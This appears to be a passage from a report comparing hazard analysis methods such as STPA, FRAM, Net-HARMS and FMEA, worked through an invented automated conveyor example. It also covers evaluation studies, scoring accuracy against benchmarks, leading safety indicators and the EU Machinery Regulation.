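In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, would not deploy. Leveson and Thomas write that the pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly raised engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit an embankment beside a highway. Raising the power would have been reasonable if the reversers had been working, as the pilots' experience suggested they were.

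Basic STPA allows for mistaken beliefs like this, but France's 2017 MIT thesis, *Engineering for humans*, argues that the method gives analysts little guidance on why people behave as they do. Her extension helps them investigate why an unsafe action might have seemed appropriate at the time. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, a 2016 presentation by Green, Vernacchia and colleagues from General Motors and MIT, divides a person's process model into the state of the equipment, how the equipment behaves, and the environment, and also includes how the person updates that model.

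Suppose that the unsafe action is "operator does not inhibit automatic start while a worker is in the chute".

| Part of the operator's process model | What the operator believes | Correct? | Reason for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the belt | It is still and available | Yes | The screen shows this |
| Behaviour of the belt | It will start when the bin is full | Yes | Training and experience |
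| Environment | Nobody is at the belt | No | There is no permit on file |

The mistake is in how the operator learns about people at the belt. One of Harrington's prompts for finding such mistakes describes a person who treats feedback as a direct sign of the system's state when it measures something else. The permit file records paperwork, and it matches workers' locations only as long as they all request permits. When somebody clears the chute without a permit and nothing goes wrong, the operator never hears about it, so the event doesn't correct the operator's belief that the file shows who is at the belt.

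Other prompts concern shared responsibility. The operator may assume the supervisor would report anyone at the belt, while the supervisor assumes the operator would see them. A person who is supposed to verify information may also start skipping the check because it rarely finds an error.

The field worker mistakenly believes that a stopped belt stays stopped. Telling both people to be more careful would not change what either of them believes. It would help more if the operator's screen distinguished "stopped by someone at the belt" from "stopped in sequence", and if a light beside the chute showed when automatic start is enabled.

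France used her extension to compare four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied it to how pilots controlled the aircraft's pitch in scenarios from the Air France 447 accident. These applications show that analysts can use the extension, but they don't show whether it helps analysts find more real hazards. That would need a separate test. Analysts can also easily invent a plausible belief for someone else. The explanation for the conveyor operator fits because the example is invented, but at a real plant the analysts would have to ask the operator.

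### How ordinary variations combine

An analyst using STPA assumes the worst case, so does not need to know how long it takes to dig out a chute. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, depends on such details. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, developed it from the observation that people and machines never do a job exactly the same way twice. Most of this variation is harmless, and some is useful because it helps people cope with changing conditions. But ordinary variations can occasionally coincide and cause an accident. Hollnagel called this "resonance", after the way small, well-timed pushes on a swing add up.

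The analyst first lists functions, which are things that people or equipment do, and describes each one by six aspects. Three functions of the conveyor job might look like this:

| Aspect | Feed the bin | Clear the chute | Start the belt automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: what starts the function or what it changes | Crushed coal | Blocked chute | High bin level |
| Output: the result | Rising bin level | Clear chute | Moving belt |
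| Precondition: what must be true first | Room in the bin | Belt is still | Belt is still and available |
| Resource: what the function uses | Crusher and feeder | Worker and shovel | Motor with power |
| Control: what guides it | Production target | Procedure and crew habits | Software sequence |
| Time: when it has to happen | During the shift | Before the bin overflows | As soon as the level is high |

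Functions connect when the output of one becomes an aspect of another. Feeding the bin eventually raises its level high enough to trigger the automatic start. A still belt is a precondition for both clearing the chute and starting the belt, so pressing the local stop allows both. The automatic start then moves the belt, which removes the condition that makes clearing the chute safe.

The analyst next considers how each function varies. Suppose the software normally starts the belt ten minutes after the blockage, and the worker normally finishes after five. Three things can change on a wet day. Operators who are behind on production feed the bin 25% faster, which shortens the ten minutes to eight. Sticky coal makes the digging take two minutes longer. Coal also heaps up under the level sensor, so the software starts the belt after four-fifths of the usual filling time.

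| What varies | Worker finishes (minutes) | Belt starts (minutes) | Time to spare (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Faster feed | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Slower digging | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Early sensor signal | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Faster feed and slower digging | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Slower digging and early sensor signal | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Faster feed and early sensor signal | 5 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| All three | 7 | 6.4 | −0.6 |

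The worker is safe with any one or two of the variations, but with all three, the belt starts 36 seconds before the worker finishes. The variations are likely to occur together, because wet coal causes two of them, and a morning of blockages would give the operators a reason to speed up the feed.

This helps explain why a sensible crew would trust the local stop. They normally have five minutes to spare, and nothing warns them when that margin disappears. The plant could increase the margin by slowing the feed whenever the belt stops. But the worker would still be relying on it, so cutting the power when the hatch is open would be safer.

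The analysis depends on how well the analyst knows how people actually do the work. The analyst has to watch people clear the chute in both wet and dry weather, or at least ask them how they do it in each. If the analyst relies on the written procedure, the table will list "belt is isolated" as the precondition for clearing the chute and will not show the conflict.

The analyst also has to decide which functions and variations matter, because there are too many combinations to check. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, describes FRAM diagrams as specifying the steps in a process. This suggests a practical difference from her own method, STPA, which ties each unsafe command to a particular controller. A FRAM diagram can show that the automatic start conflicts with digging without showing who is responsible for preventing the conflict.

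### Risks that create other risks

Clare Dallat, Paul Salmon and Natassia Goode designed the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System, or Net-HARMS, to find risks that arise from other risks. The analyst divides the work into tasks and draws a network showing which tasks affect each other. The analyst then uses a standard list to consider what could go wrong with each task, such as someone omitting it, doing it at the wrong time, doing it badly or failing to pass on information. For each of these risks, the analyst follows the links to the connected tasks and uses the list again to see what new risks it would create there.

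At the conveyor, the first round might produce "worker omits the permit request". In the second round, the analyst follows the link to the supervisor's isolation check, which the supervisor omits because no request has arrived. Another link leads to the operator's task of monitoring the belt. The operator does not know about the job and leaves automatic start enabled. The task analysis of the blocked chute had the same gap in the supervisor's check, but the second round of Net-HARMS prompts the analyst to look for it.

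The second round also produces many possibilities to review. If there are ten tasks and each can go wrong in ten ways, the first round gives 100 risks. If each task has links to three others, the second round gives 100 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 possibilities, which would take 250 hours to discuss at five minutes each. Most would be trivial or impossible, but someone has to decide which ones are.

As with STPA and FRAM, the analyst can find only interactions between things that are in the model. The conveyor network has to include the automatic start as a task, even though no person does it. If the network contains only people's jobs, the analyst can follow every link from the missing permit without discovering that the belt can start by itself.

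## How well do the methods perform when they are tested?

The STPA Handbook makes the boldest claim about these methods. Leveson and Thomas write that many people have compared STPA with fault trees, HAZOP, event trees and FMECA, which is FMEA with a ranking of how critical each failure is. They say that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing had failed.

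If they are right, a company that does an STPA hardly needs the other methods. Comparisons published by other researchers have had more mixed results. Who ran each comparison matters, because people who invented or teach a method have a stake in how well it does.

### Does STPA find everything that older methods find?

The clearest counterexample is *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). It covers a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier paper. The group then did an FMEA and compared the two lists of hazards. The FMEA list had 21 hazards and the STPA list had 22, but only 13 were on both.

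An STPA can therefore miss things that an FMEA finds. Leveson and Thomas may not have counted this paper among their evaluations, and a more experienced analyst might have found the other eight. But the claim that STPA finds everything could not be tested if every miss could be blamed on the analyst. A better objection is that matching the lists took judgement. Some STPA entries were broader than the FMEA ones, and two each covered two FMEA entries, so stricter matching would have changed the counts. Sulaman and colleagues, who had no part in developing either method, concluded that the two gave similar results.

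Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues at VTT (2023) compared STPA with HAZOP in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*. They applied both methods to a planned fleet of driverless carriers that would move containers around a port, sharing the roads with trucks, manually driven machines, cyclists and people on foot. Three researchers did the STPA and two did the HAZOP, in about the same time. The teams had agreed on a description of the system and exchanged some ideas at the start, so their results weren't fully independent.

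The teams found mostly similar scenarios. STPA's four kinds of unsafe command resemble HAZOP guide words such as "early" and "late", and both teams readily identified commands that arrived late or in the wrong order. Heikkilä and colleagues saw a deeper difference in the methods' assumptions. A HAZOP team looks for departures from the design, so it assumes that the intended function is safe, whereas an STPA team doesn't make that assumption. The researchers chose not to judge the methods by the number of scenarios, so their paper doesn't show how many additional hazards, if any, were found because of this difference.

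Their experience probably favoured HAZOP. Only one of the three people on the STPA team had used STPA before, and one author, Tiusanen, had used HAZOP at the Kiruna mine. They still thought STPA complements HAZOP and might even replace it, if further research supports that. They also noted that the handbook gives no direct references for its claims that STPA finds more and takes fewer resources.

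*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) supports part of the handbook's claim. Koivisto, of the consultancy Jensen Hughes, analysed a backup system that keeps spent fuel covered with water at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, and compared the results with the plant's existing risk model. For that model, engineers had used FMEA to list 40 ways 27 components could fail, and a separate method to identify four operator errors. The STPA included all 40 failures, as well as scenarios similar to each of the four errors. It also described the errors in more detail than the existing model, which, for example, gives a single probability for an operator either not recognising that the system is needed or not managing to operate it.

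Even so, Koivisto judged that STPA seemed to offer little benefit for the extra time it took. But Loviisa did little to test what STPA is supposed to do best. The system has no automated control, and people start the pump themselves, so an analyst had few software interactions to find.

In *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety*, the thesis about the aircraft manufacturer that was introducing automated vehicles, Peper (2017) tested STPA on a case closer to the conveyor. The company wanted to know whether STPA would work better than the task-based risk assessment that industry standards recommend. Two teams analysed the same semi-automated process several months apart, with as few people in common as possible. A long-serving company expert led the standard assessment and a newly trained employee led the STPA, which should have put STPA at a disadvantage. Peper observed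 both teams, interviewed some of their members, and concluded that STPA was better equipped for modern factories.

The criteria probably favoured STPA, however. Peper and people at the company chose them, and they included whether an analysis covers accidents beyond hardware failures, flaws in requirements, the role of management, and the reasons why people act as they do. Leveson, who supervised the thesis, designed STPA to cover exactly these things. An analysis could also meet all of the criteria and still miss a hazard that later kills someone. Peper's conclusion may well be right, but it would be more convincing if somebody unconnected with STPA had reached it by counting real hazards.

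### A blind test in a nuclear plant

In a blind test, analysts study a system that is known to have had a problem, without being told what the problem was. Thomas describes one in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, a set of slides on digital instrumentation and control. The test was apparently part of research sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The system injects coolant into a nuclear reactor. A steam-driven turbine pumps the water, and a controller adjusts a valve to regulate the turbine's speed. Plants had experienced a problem with this system even though no component had failed.

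The analysts identified "open the valve further" as a hazardous command if the turbine was already running too fast, whatever the flow of water. They then looked for reasons the controller might give this command. One was that the signal enabling the controller could arrive too late after the steam valve opened. Thomas reports that the analysts had found the problem.

This is good evidence that people can use STPA to find, without hindsight, a real hazard in which nothing has failed. But the test covered only one problem, so the analysts could only succeed or fail. They also listed many other possible causes, including a failed sensor, a corrupted signal and a valve that opens too slowly. A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, and Thomas doesn't report how many of the others mattered.

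Thomas also has an interest in the result, as a co-author of the handbook. People who develop and teach STPA have taken part in several of its evaluations, including *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

The handbook's claim looks too broad. Sulaman's STPA missed eight entries that the FMEA contained, and the VTT teams did not report the many additional scenarios one would expect from the claim. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that STPA prompts people to look for hazards in equipment that is working as designed.

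### What did people who tried the methods think?

Hassall and colleagues, at the University of Queensland, asked people in the mining industry to try four methods and rate them. They held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine participants. One covered driverless haulage, one covered automated longwall mining (in which a machine cuts coal along a wide underground face), and one covered a remotely operated coal plant. Participants rated each method from 1 to 5 for how well it helped them find threats, assess their impact and choose what to do about them. The overall score combines these three ratings.

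| Method | Finding threats | Assessing impact | Choosing actions | Overall | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 4.25 | 3.50 | 4.13 | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 4.13 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 4.00 | 3.89 | 3.44 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.71 | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.70 | 3.63 |

SAfER came first overall, and participants found STPA the hardest to learn. In the survey, SAfER scored highest for finding threats and HAZID scored highest for assessing impact, but the report's abstract reverses these two results.

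The overall scores are too close to rank the methods. Nobody collected the final survey from the haulage workshop, so each score comes from nine people at most. If one of the eight people who rated SAfER had scored it two points lower on each of the three questions, its overall score would have dropped from 3.96 to 3.71, level with FMECA.

The schedule could also have affected the ratings. Every workshop began with HAZID, then covered FMECA, SAfER and STPA in that order. By the time participants reached STPA, they had been discussing the same system since the morning, so they knew it better but were probably more tired. No group had time to complete a SAfER analysis. Most participants had used HAZID before and hardly any had used SAfER or STPA, so novelty may have helped or hurt the newer methods' ratings. Maureen Hassall, the report's first author, was also one of the developers of SAfER.

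These scores are opinions about usefulness, which matter because a company won't get much from a method that its staff dislike. But participants could not judge how many hazards their group had missed, because nobody had mentioned those hazards. When the researchers examined the analyses, they reported that each method had identified similar information.

### How can anyone measure accuracy?

A stricter test compares an analyst's list of hazards with a benchmark, usually a list that experts have prepared. A hazard on both lists is a hit, one only on the benchmark is a miss, and one only on the analyst's list is a false alarm. A correct rejection is something that could have been listed but is on neither list.

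Suppose a researcher draws up 100 possible hazards, and the experts consider 50 of them real. An analyst who hasn't seen the experts' answers produces these invented results:

| | In the benchmark | Not in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst lists it** | 30 hits | 15 false alarms |
| **Analyst does not list it** | 20 misses | 35 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. On its own, this figure rewards people for listing everything they can think of. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts. With H for hits, M for misses, F for false alarms and R for correct rejections, the formula is:

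MCC = (H × R − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(R + F)(R + M)]

For this analyst:

MCC = (30 × 35 − 15 × 20) / √(45 × 50 × 50 × 55) = 750 / 2,487 ≈ 0.30

An MCC of 1 means that the analyst agreed with the benchmark on everything, 0 means that the list was no better than chance, and −1 means that the analyst disagreed with the benchmark on everything. The analyst who scored 0.30 did better than chance, but not by much. Another analyst might list 97 of the 100 possibilities and score 49 hits, 1 miss, 48 false alarms and 2 correct rejections. The hit rate would be 98%, but the MCC would be only about 0.06, because the list barely separates real hazards from the rest.

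In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) used this kind of scoring to test STPA, Net-HARMS and EAST-BL. In EAST-BL, analysts consider what would happen if links between people, tasks or information broke. The researchers assessed validity by comparing analysts' results with a benchmark, and reliability by checking whether the same analyst got similar results when repeating the work.

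STPA produced the longest list of risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant difference between them. STPA's longer list is therefore not evidence of greater accuracy. The methods may still differ, since a small study can easily miss a real difference.

The weak reliability is arguably more worrying than the lack of a best method. If one person can use the same method twice on the same system and get noticeably different lists of hazards, a hazard's absence from a single analysis is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Hulme's *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS* also reports weak to moderate results for that method, based on the MCC. Paul Salmon, who helped design Net-HARMS, co-wrote the 2022 study, so he had no obvious reason to want such a modest result.

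STPA did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, by McCormack, Read and Hulme. Four analysts assessed the same hypothetical system of manual work, each using a different method (STPA, FRAM, Net-HARMS or EAST-BL). The STPA analyst had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest MCC. But because only one person used each method, we can't tell whether STPA's results were due to the method or the analyst.

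### Several people find more than one

The designers of Net-HARMS tested how well other people could use it. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared the work of two groups of participants with an expert analysis. Individual participants in both groups did poorly. Validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled everyone's results, and they concluded that the method achieves high validity when used this way.

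Pooling analysts' findings can greatly increase the share of hazards found. If five analysts each find 30% of the hazards independently, the chance that all of them miss a particular hazard is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so together they would find about 83%.

Pooling analysts' lists also adds false alarms. If five analysts each wrongly list 10% of the harmless possibilities, and their errors are independent, the pooled list will include about 41% of them. Somebody has to review these, but an unnecessary review usually does much less harm than missing a fatal hazard. Pooling works less well when analysts think alike. Five control engineers might all be unaware that workers clear the chute without isolating the belt, and adding a sixth would help less than adding one field worker.

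Dallat and Salmon wrote the expert analysis themselves, and specialists in the subject reviewed it. The test therefore measured how closely participants agreed with two of the method's designers. When a specialist examined the false alarms, some looked like credible risks, so the scoring may have penalised participants for finding risks the designers had missed.

### Why does nobody have a complete list to score against?

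Making a complete list of a system's hazards is itself a hazard analysis, with the same blind spots. If nobody who wrote the benchmark knew that workers reach into the chute, an analyst who identified that hazard would be marked as raising a false alarm, and one who missed it would be credited with a correct rejection. The scoring would therefore be reversed for hazards in unmonitored interactions, which matter most here.

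Such errors can change the score a lot. In the invented example, if 10 of the 15 false alarms turn out to be real hazards that the experts missed, the analyst has 40 hits, 20 misses, 5 false alarms and 35 correct rejections. The MCC then rises from 0.30 to 0.53, although the analyst's list has not changed.

The number of correct rejections also depends partly on the researcher, who has to decide how many harmless possibilities to count because analysts don't list them all in practice. Adding 300 obviously irrelevant ones, such as "the supervisor's pen runs out", would raise the original score from 0.30 to 0.58.

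The other studies used different substitutes for a complete list of hazards. Koivisto used an older risk model, so a hazard missing from that model could not count as one that STPA missed. Thomas used only one problem, though it was certainly real because it had already occurred. A researcher could also put hazards into a fictional plant and see who finds them, but the list would omit any the researcher had not imagined.

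When two people search separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. In the collision avoidance study, the STPA contained 13 of the 21 entries in the FMEA, or 62%. If it had also found 62% of everything there was to find, its 22 entries would imply a total of:

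22 × 21 / 13 ≈ 36

The two analyses together found 30 problems, so about six would have escaped both, for a total of 36. This assumes that the FMEA's entries were no easier for the STPA to find than the rest. But some problems are easier than others for any method to find, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. The matching between the lists was also imprecise. The total is therefore crude, and probably a minimum, but it is a reason not to assume that two lists are complete because they largely agree.

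### Is it better to combine methods?

EPRI compared six methods for analysing digital control systems in nuclear plants and presented the work in 2014 to a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee Meeting* (2015), EPRI's representatives said that analysts had to combine several methods because no single one was sufficient. Their four main methods were event trees, STPA, and two kinds of FMEA, one based on functions and the other on components.

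EPRI then sponsored a combined method developed at Sandia National Laboratories. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes the method. Analysts use STPA to list unsafe commands, then add these to a fault tree alongside the broken parts it would normally contain. Williams and Clark, who work at Sandia, tried it on an invented system that removes heat from a reactor through two steam generators. The ordinary fault tree gave 36 combinations of events that would disable the system. The combined tree gave 256, including 100 that consisted entirely of unsafe commands, with no hardware failure.

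The sevenfold increase from 36 to 256 combinations overstates how much the analysts added, because combinations multiply. The system is lost only if both generators are lost. The totals fit a tree with six hardware failures for each generator (6 × 6 = 36), to which the analysts added ten unsafe commands for each (16 × 16 = 256). On that reading, they added 20 events to the original 12. This is still a substantial gain, especially as the ordinary tree contained none of the 100 combinations without a hardware failure. But the plant was invented, so nobody could check which combinations would happen in practice.

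Hassall and colleagues also favour a combination of methods. They suggest starting with a diagram like the one in STPA, which participants liked because it helped the group agree on how the system worked. The team would then use HAZID for an existing system, or an FMECA based on STPA's commands for a new one, and finish with a revised version of SAfER. They propose investigating this combination but have not tested it.

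Either list in Sulaman's comparison would have left out eight or nine of the 30 known entries on its own. The gain from combining them may come from using a second method, or simply from doing a second analysis, since the STPA and the FMEA were done separately, at different times. Individuals agree poorly with a benchmark, and even with their own earlier results, so a second STPA by somebody else might have added just as many entries as the FMEA did. To find out, researchers would need several people to use each method on the same system, and then compare what a second method adds with what a second person adds.

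None of these studies did that, so a company that can afford two analyses would be wise to use a different method and different people for each. One team could start from the commands and the other from the jobs, and at least one team could include a field worker. The teams should keep their lists separate until both have finished, because once they exchange ideas, the overlap between the lists no longer indicates how much both teams are likely to have missed.

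## How can hazards missed at the design stage be found during operation?

Even two teams working separately will miss some of the same hazards, and the plant will keep changing after they finish. But a running plant produces records that its designers never had of what people and machines actually do. Someone has to decide in advance what to look for in those records. NASA's space shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia in 2003, and Leveson (2015) writes in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* that none of them helped to predict the loss.

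### Turning an assumption into a check

Leveson proposes looking for signs that an assumption behind the hazard analysis is false or becoming false. For each sign, the company writes down the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. It also makes a named person responsible.

She asks only whether an assumption could fail during the system's lifetime, because estimates of how likely it is to fail are often poor. Boeing, for example, assumed that a battery failure on its 787 airliner would happen once in 10 million flight hours, but there were two in the first 52,000.

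At the invented plant, the automatic start is safe only if nobody is at the belt when the screen shows "available". The plant can check this from records it already has, by comparing the control system's log of every local stop press with the supervisor's isolation permits. If someone pressed the stop when no permit was in force for that belt, they were probably standing beside a belt that could start.

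| Part of the check | Entry for the conveyor |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Nobody is at the belt when it shows "available" |
| Observable sign | A local stop without a matching isolation permit |
| Threshold | One |
| Owner | Safety engineer, who compares the two records every morning |
| Action | Inhibit automatic start that day and set the feed to stop if the bin fills; ask the crew why they did not isolate the belt; correct the hazard analysis |

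The threshold is one because a single exception disproves "nobody". Suppose the first week's log contains eight local stops and only one has a matching permit. The engineer asks about the other seven and learns that two were button tests and five were for blockages. The plant has found the missing hazard, although the belt has not moved with anyone in reach and nobody has reported a near miss.

The plant should agree on the action beforehand, since people tend to explain away bad news. Leveson gives the example of the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which released toxic gas in 1984. An audit two years earlier had found many safety devices broken or inadequate, and the company never made sure they were fixed. She suggests that the person responsible for a check may need to be independent of managers under competing pressures, so the owner here is not the production manager.

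This check can miss cases. If the blockage has already tripped the motor, the worker has no reason to press the local stop, so the log has no entry. A supervisor who wanted fewer exceptions could also issue one permit for the whole shift, and every stop would match a permit even though the belt still had power. A sensor on the isolating switch would be harder to get around with paperwork.

Some warning signs appear before people start breaking a rule. After the Columbia accident, NASA set up independent reviewers to approve technical decisions. Leveson points out that if approvals became slow, engineers might start working around the reviewers, so a rising approval time would be a warning. Similarly, if permits at the plant took longer to approve, workers might start working without them.

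| Assumption | Observable sign | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers can get a permit quickly enough to bother | Time from request to permit | Average above ten minutes in any week | Maintenance manager | Add a second person who can issue permits |
| "Inhibited" means that the belt cannot start | Inhibit command with no reply from the belt's controller | One | Control engineer | Show "not confirmed" until the reply arrives |
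| The operator can stop an unsafe start | Result of a trial run with a dummy in the chute | One failure | Safety engineer | Stop counting the operator as a safeguard |

Leveson describes a small trial of a version of this approach, in which Dokas and colleagues added a search for warning signs to STPA and used it at a drinking water plant. They found 43 signs, six of which staff were already using, and the plant adopted 14 as part of its safety management. This shows that staff found some of the signs useful, but not that the signs prevented accidents. *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* (2026) proposes something similar for British roads, where the organisations that influence road safety would list their assumptions and monitor them throughout the system's life.

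### What can other checks reveal?

An assumption check can test only assumptions that somebody has written down. Other checks can find assumptions that nobody thought to write down, but each can stop working without any sign.

| Check | What it can reveal at the conveyor | How it can fail silently |
|---|---|---|
| Presence detection | Someone within reach whom nobody has reported | The worker stands outside the sensor's field |
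| Area access control | Who has entered the area and not left | Two people enter on one card |
| Interlock on the hatch | How often people open it while the belt has power | A worker tapes the switch down |
| Near-miss reports | Why people did something, and events that no sensor covers | People stop reporting |
| Observation of work as done | The crew's habit of using only the local stop | The crew isolates the belt because someone is watching |
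| Review of changes | A new setting that breaks an old assumption | Nobody submits the change for review |

Staff can more easily notice that a check has failed if they know roughly how often it should produce a result. The chute blocks about six times a week, so a hatch switch that records no openings for a week is probably broken or taped down. People can also disable a warning while leaving the device working. At Bhopal, after the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool was turned off, the plant raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning.

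Near-miss reports are valuable because a person can explain what happened, but people have to be willing to write them. At a mine in Western Australia, a light vehicle failed to give way to a driverless truck and passed within ten metres of it after the truck braked. According to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, the driver neither stopped nor reported the incident, which was discovered through replays of recorded data. The white paper suggests that the driver deliberately drove in front of the truck, trusting it to stop. Relying on reports alone would have missed the incident and the habit that may have caused it.

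A conveyor worker who skipped isolation has to admit it when reporting a near miss. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, point to aviation's "just culture", which is part of EU law. Under it, people are not punished for actions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. A plant that wants honest reports would have to say in advance how it will treat a shortcut that the whole crew takes.

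Observers can reduce the effect of their presence by visiting often, including on wet night shifts, and by asking about the job as well as watching it.

Leveson suggests listing in advance the kinds of change that would require a new analysis. At the plant, these could include changes to the bin level that triggers a start, the speed of the feed and the size of the cleaning crew. The person approving a change can then check it against the list of assumptions, which is easier than judging in general whether it affects safety. But this review would miss a crew gradually ceasing to isolate the belt, because nobody submits that for approval, so the plant still needs the morning comparison of stops and permits.

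### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose workers cleared the chute 300 times last year and the plant has no record of the belt starting with someone within reach. This doesn't prove that the job is safe, though managers may take it that way, because a start could have gone unrecorded. Let *n* be the number of interventions, *p* the chance of such a start in each one, and *d* the chance that somebody records a start if it happens. The chance of an empty record is then (1 − p × d)ⁿ.

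The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which an empty record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately:

upper bound = 3 / (n × d)

If the plant records every event, *d* is 1 and the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If it records only one event in five, the bound is 3/(300 × 0.2), or 5%. A rate of 5% would mean 15 starts a year with someone within reach. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the record cannot rule out any rate below the bound.

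Showing that an event is rare takes far more data than most plants have. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the plant would need 30,000 interventions with no recorded event if it recorded every event, or 150,000 if it recorded only one in five. At the present rate, 150,000 interventions would take 500 years.

The formula assumes that the plant has counted every intervention, that each has the same chance of an event and doesn't affect the others, and that *d* is known and constant. All of these assumptions are doubtful at the conveyor. If managers count interventions from the permit file, they leave out the jobs done with only the local stop, which are the dangerous ones. Wet coal makes a start during the work more likely, so the plant can infer little about a wet year from 300 interventions in a dry one.

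The plant could estimate *d* by comparing its reports with another source. If a month of video showed ten events and workers had reported two, *d* would be about 0.2, though ten events are too few for a precise figure. For an unmonitored interaction, *d* may be close to zero. With 300 interventions and a *d* of 0.01, the upper bound is 100%, so the clean record does not show that the interaction is safe.

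The main reason to count unmatched local stops instead of waiting for unsafe starts is that the stops are frequent and the control system logs them automatically. The plant in the example therefore learned more from one week of stops than from a year without a recorded event.

### What do the rules require?

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, sets safety requirements for new machines. As of October 2026, the 2006 Machinery Directive is still in force, and the Regulation will replace it on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists a correction that moved the date from 14 January. In CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), industry groups asked for more time for those provisions, but a Northern Ireland Assembly document from July 2026 still gives 20 January 2027 for the Regulation.

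The consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's online database of its laws, contains several requirements that bear directly on the conveyor.

| Requirement | The invented conveyor |
|---|---|
| The operator can make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system prevents a start while someone is there; if neither is possible, a warning gives people time to get clear or prevent the start | No camera, sensor or warning |
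| If a stop leaves the power connected, the system monitors and maintains the stopped condition | Software restarts the belt after a local stop |
| If blockages are likely, the machine has the protective devices and tools needed to clear them safely | Worker reaches in with the power connected |
| People can lock the isolating switch if reconnection could endanger someone | Lockable switch, but a walk away |

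A new conveyor built like this one would not meet the first three requirements. The first is especially useful because a designer can meet it without having thought of blockages. The Regulation also requires that the machine stop or be unable to start if part of an interlock or protective device is missing or fails. That covers a broken hatch switch but not a taped one, because a taped switch has not failed. However, the Regulation separately requires that guards and protective devices not be easy to bypass.

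For driverless mobile machines, the Regulation requires an enclosed zone, equipment that detects people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. If a machine needs a remote supervisor, that person must receive alerts about dangerous situations and a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation. The Regulation also requires that restoring a network connection not create a hazard, which addresses the incidents in which trucks moved when their networks returned.

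These duties apply to machines entering the market. The Regulation does not require a company to rebuild a conveyor it bought years ago, although employers have separate duties for the equipment their workers use. An old plant may therefore rely on operational checks for a long time.

The EU has already amended the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that requirements for high-risk AI in machines, such as a vision system that detects people, will move from the AI Act into the Regulation. The amendment, also on EUR-Lex, took effect on 27 July 2026 and requires the Commission to write rules that apply by 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) concerns a separate proposed amendment on digitalisation and common specifications.

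International standards give designers more detail. ISO 12100 gives general principles for assessing machinery risks. Its 2010 edition, as Tiusanen quotes it, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so a moving belt is a hazard even when nobody is near it. This definition is broader than STPA's, so a team that combines hazard lists based on the two should expect some entries not to match. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and would apply at the plant only if a robot did the digging.

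The main guidance documents for driverless mining include a 2015 code of practice from Western Australia and a 2019 ISO standard on autonomous and semi-autonomous machines. In March 2024, *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* concluded that the existing guidance paid too little attention to how people and the technology work together. A mine could follow this guidance carefully without examining how drivers use their screens.

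### Would more checks overload the operator?

Control rooms already have too many alarms, and a plant that added one for every doubtful assumption could make people less safe. Johnsen and Park cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as an accident in which operators faced many alarms and a high workload. They also observe that people can need ten minutes to notice, understand and correctly respond to a critical situation. The Machinery Regulation prohibits giving operators so much information that it overloads them.

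The objection is valid for alarms. If 20 belts each had seven unmatched stops a week, an alarm for every unmatched stop would go off 140 times a week, and almost none of those alarms would be followed by an accident.

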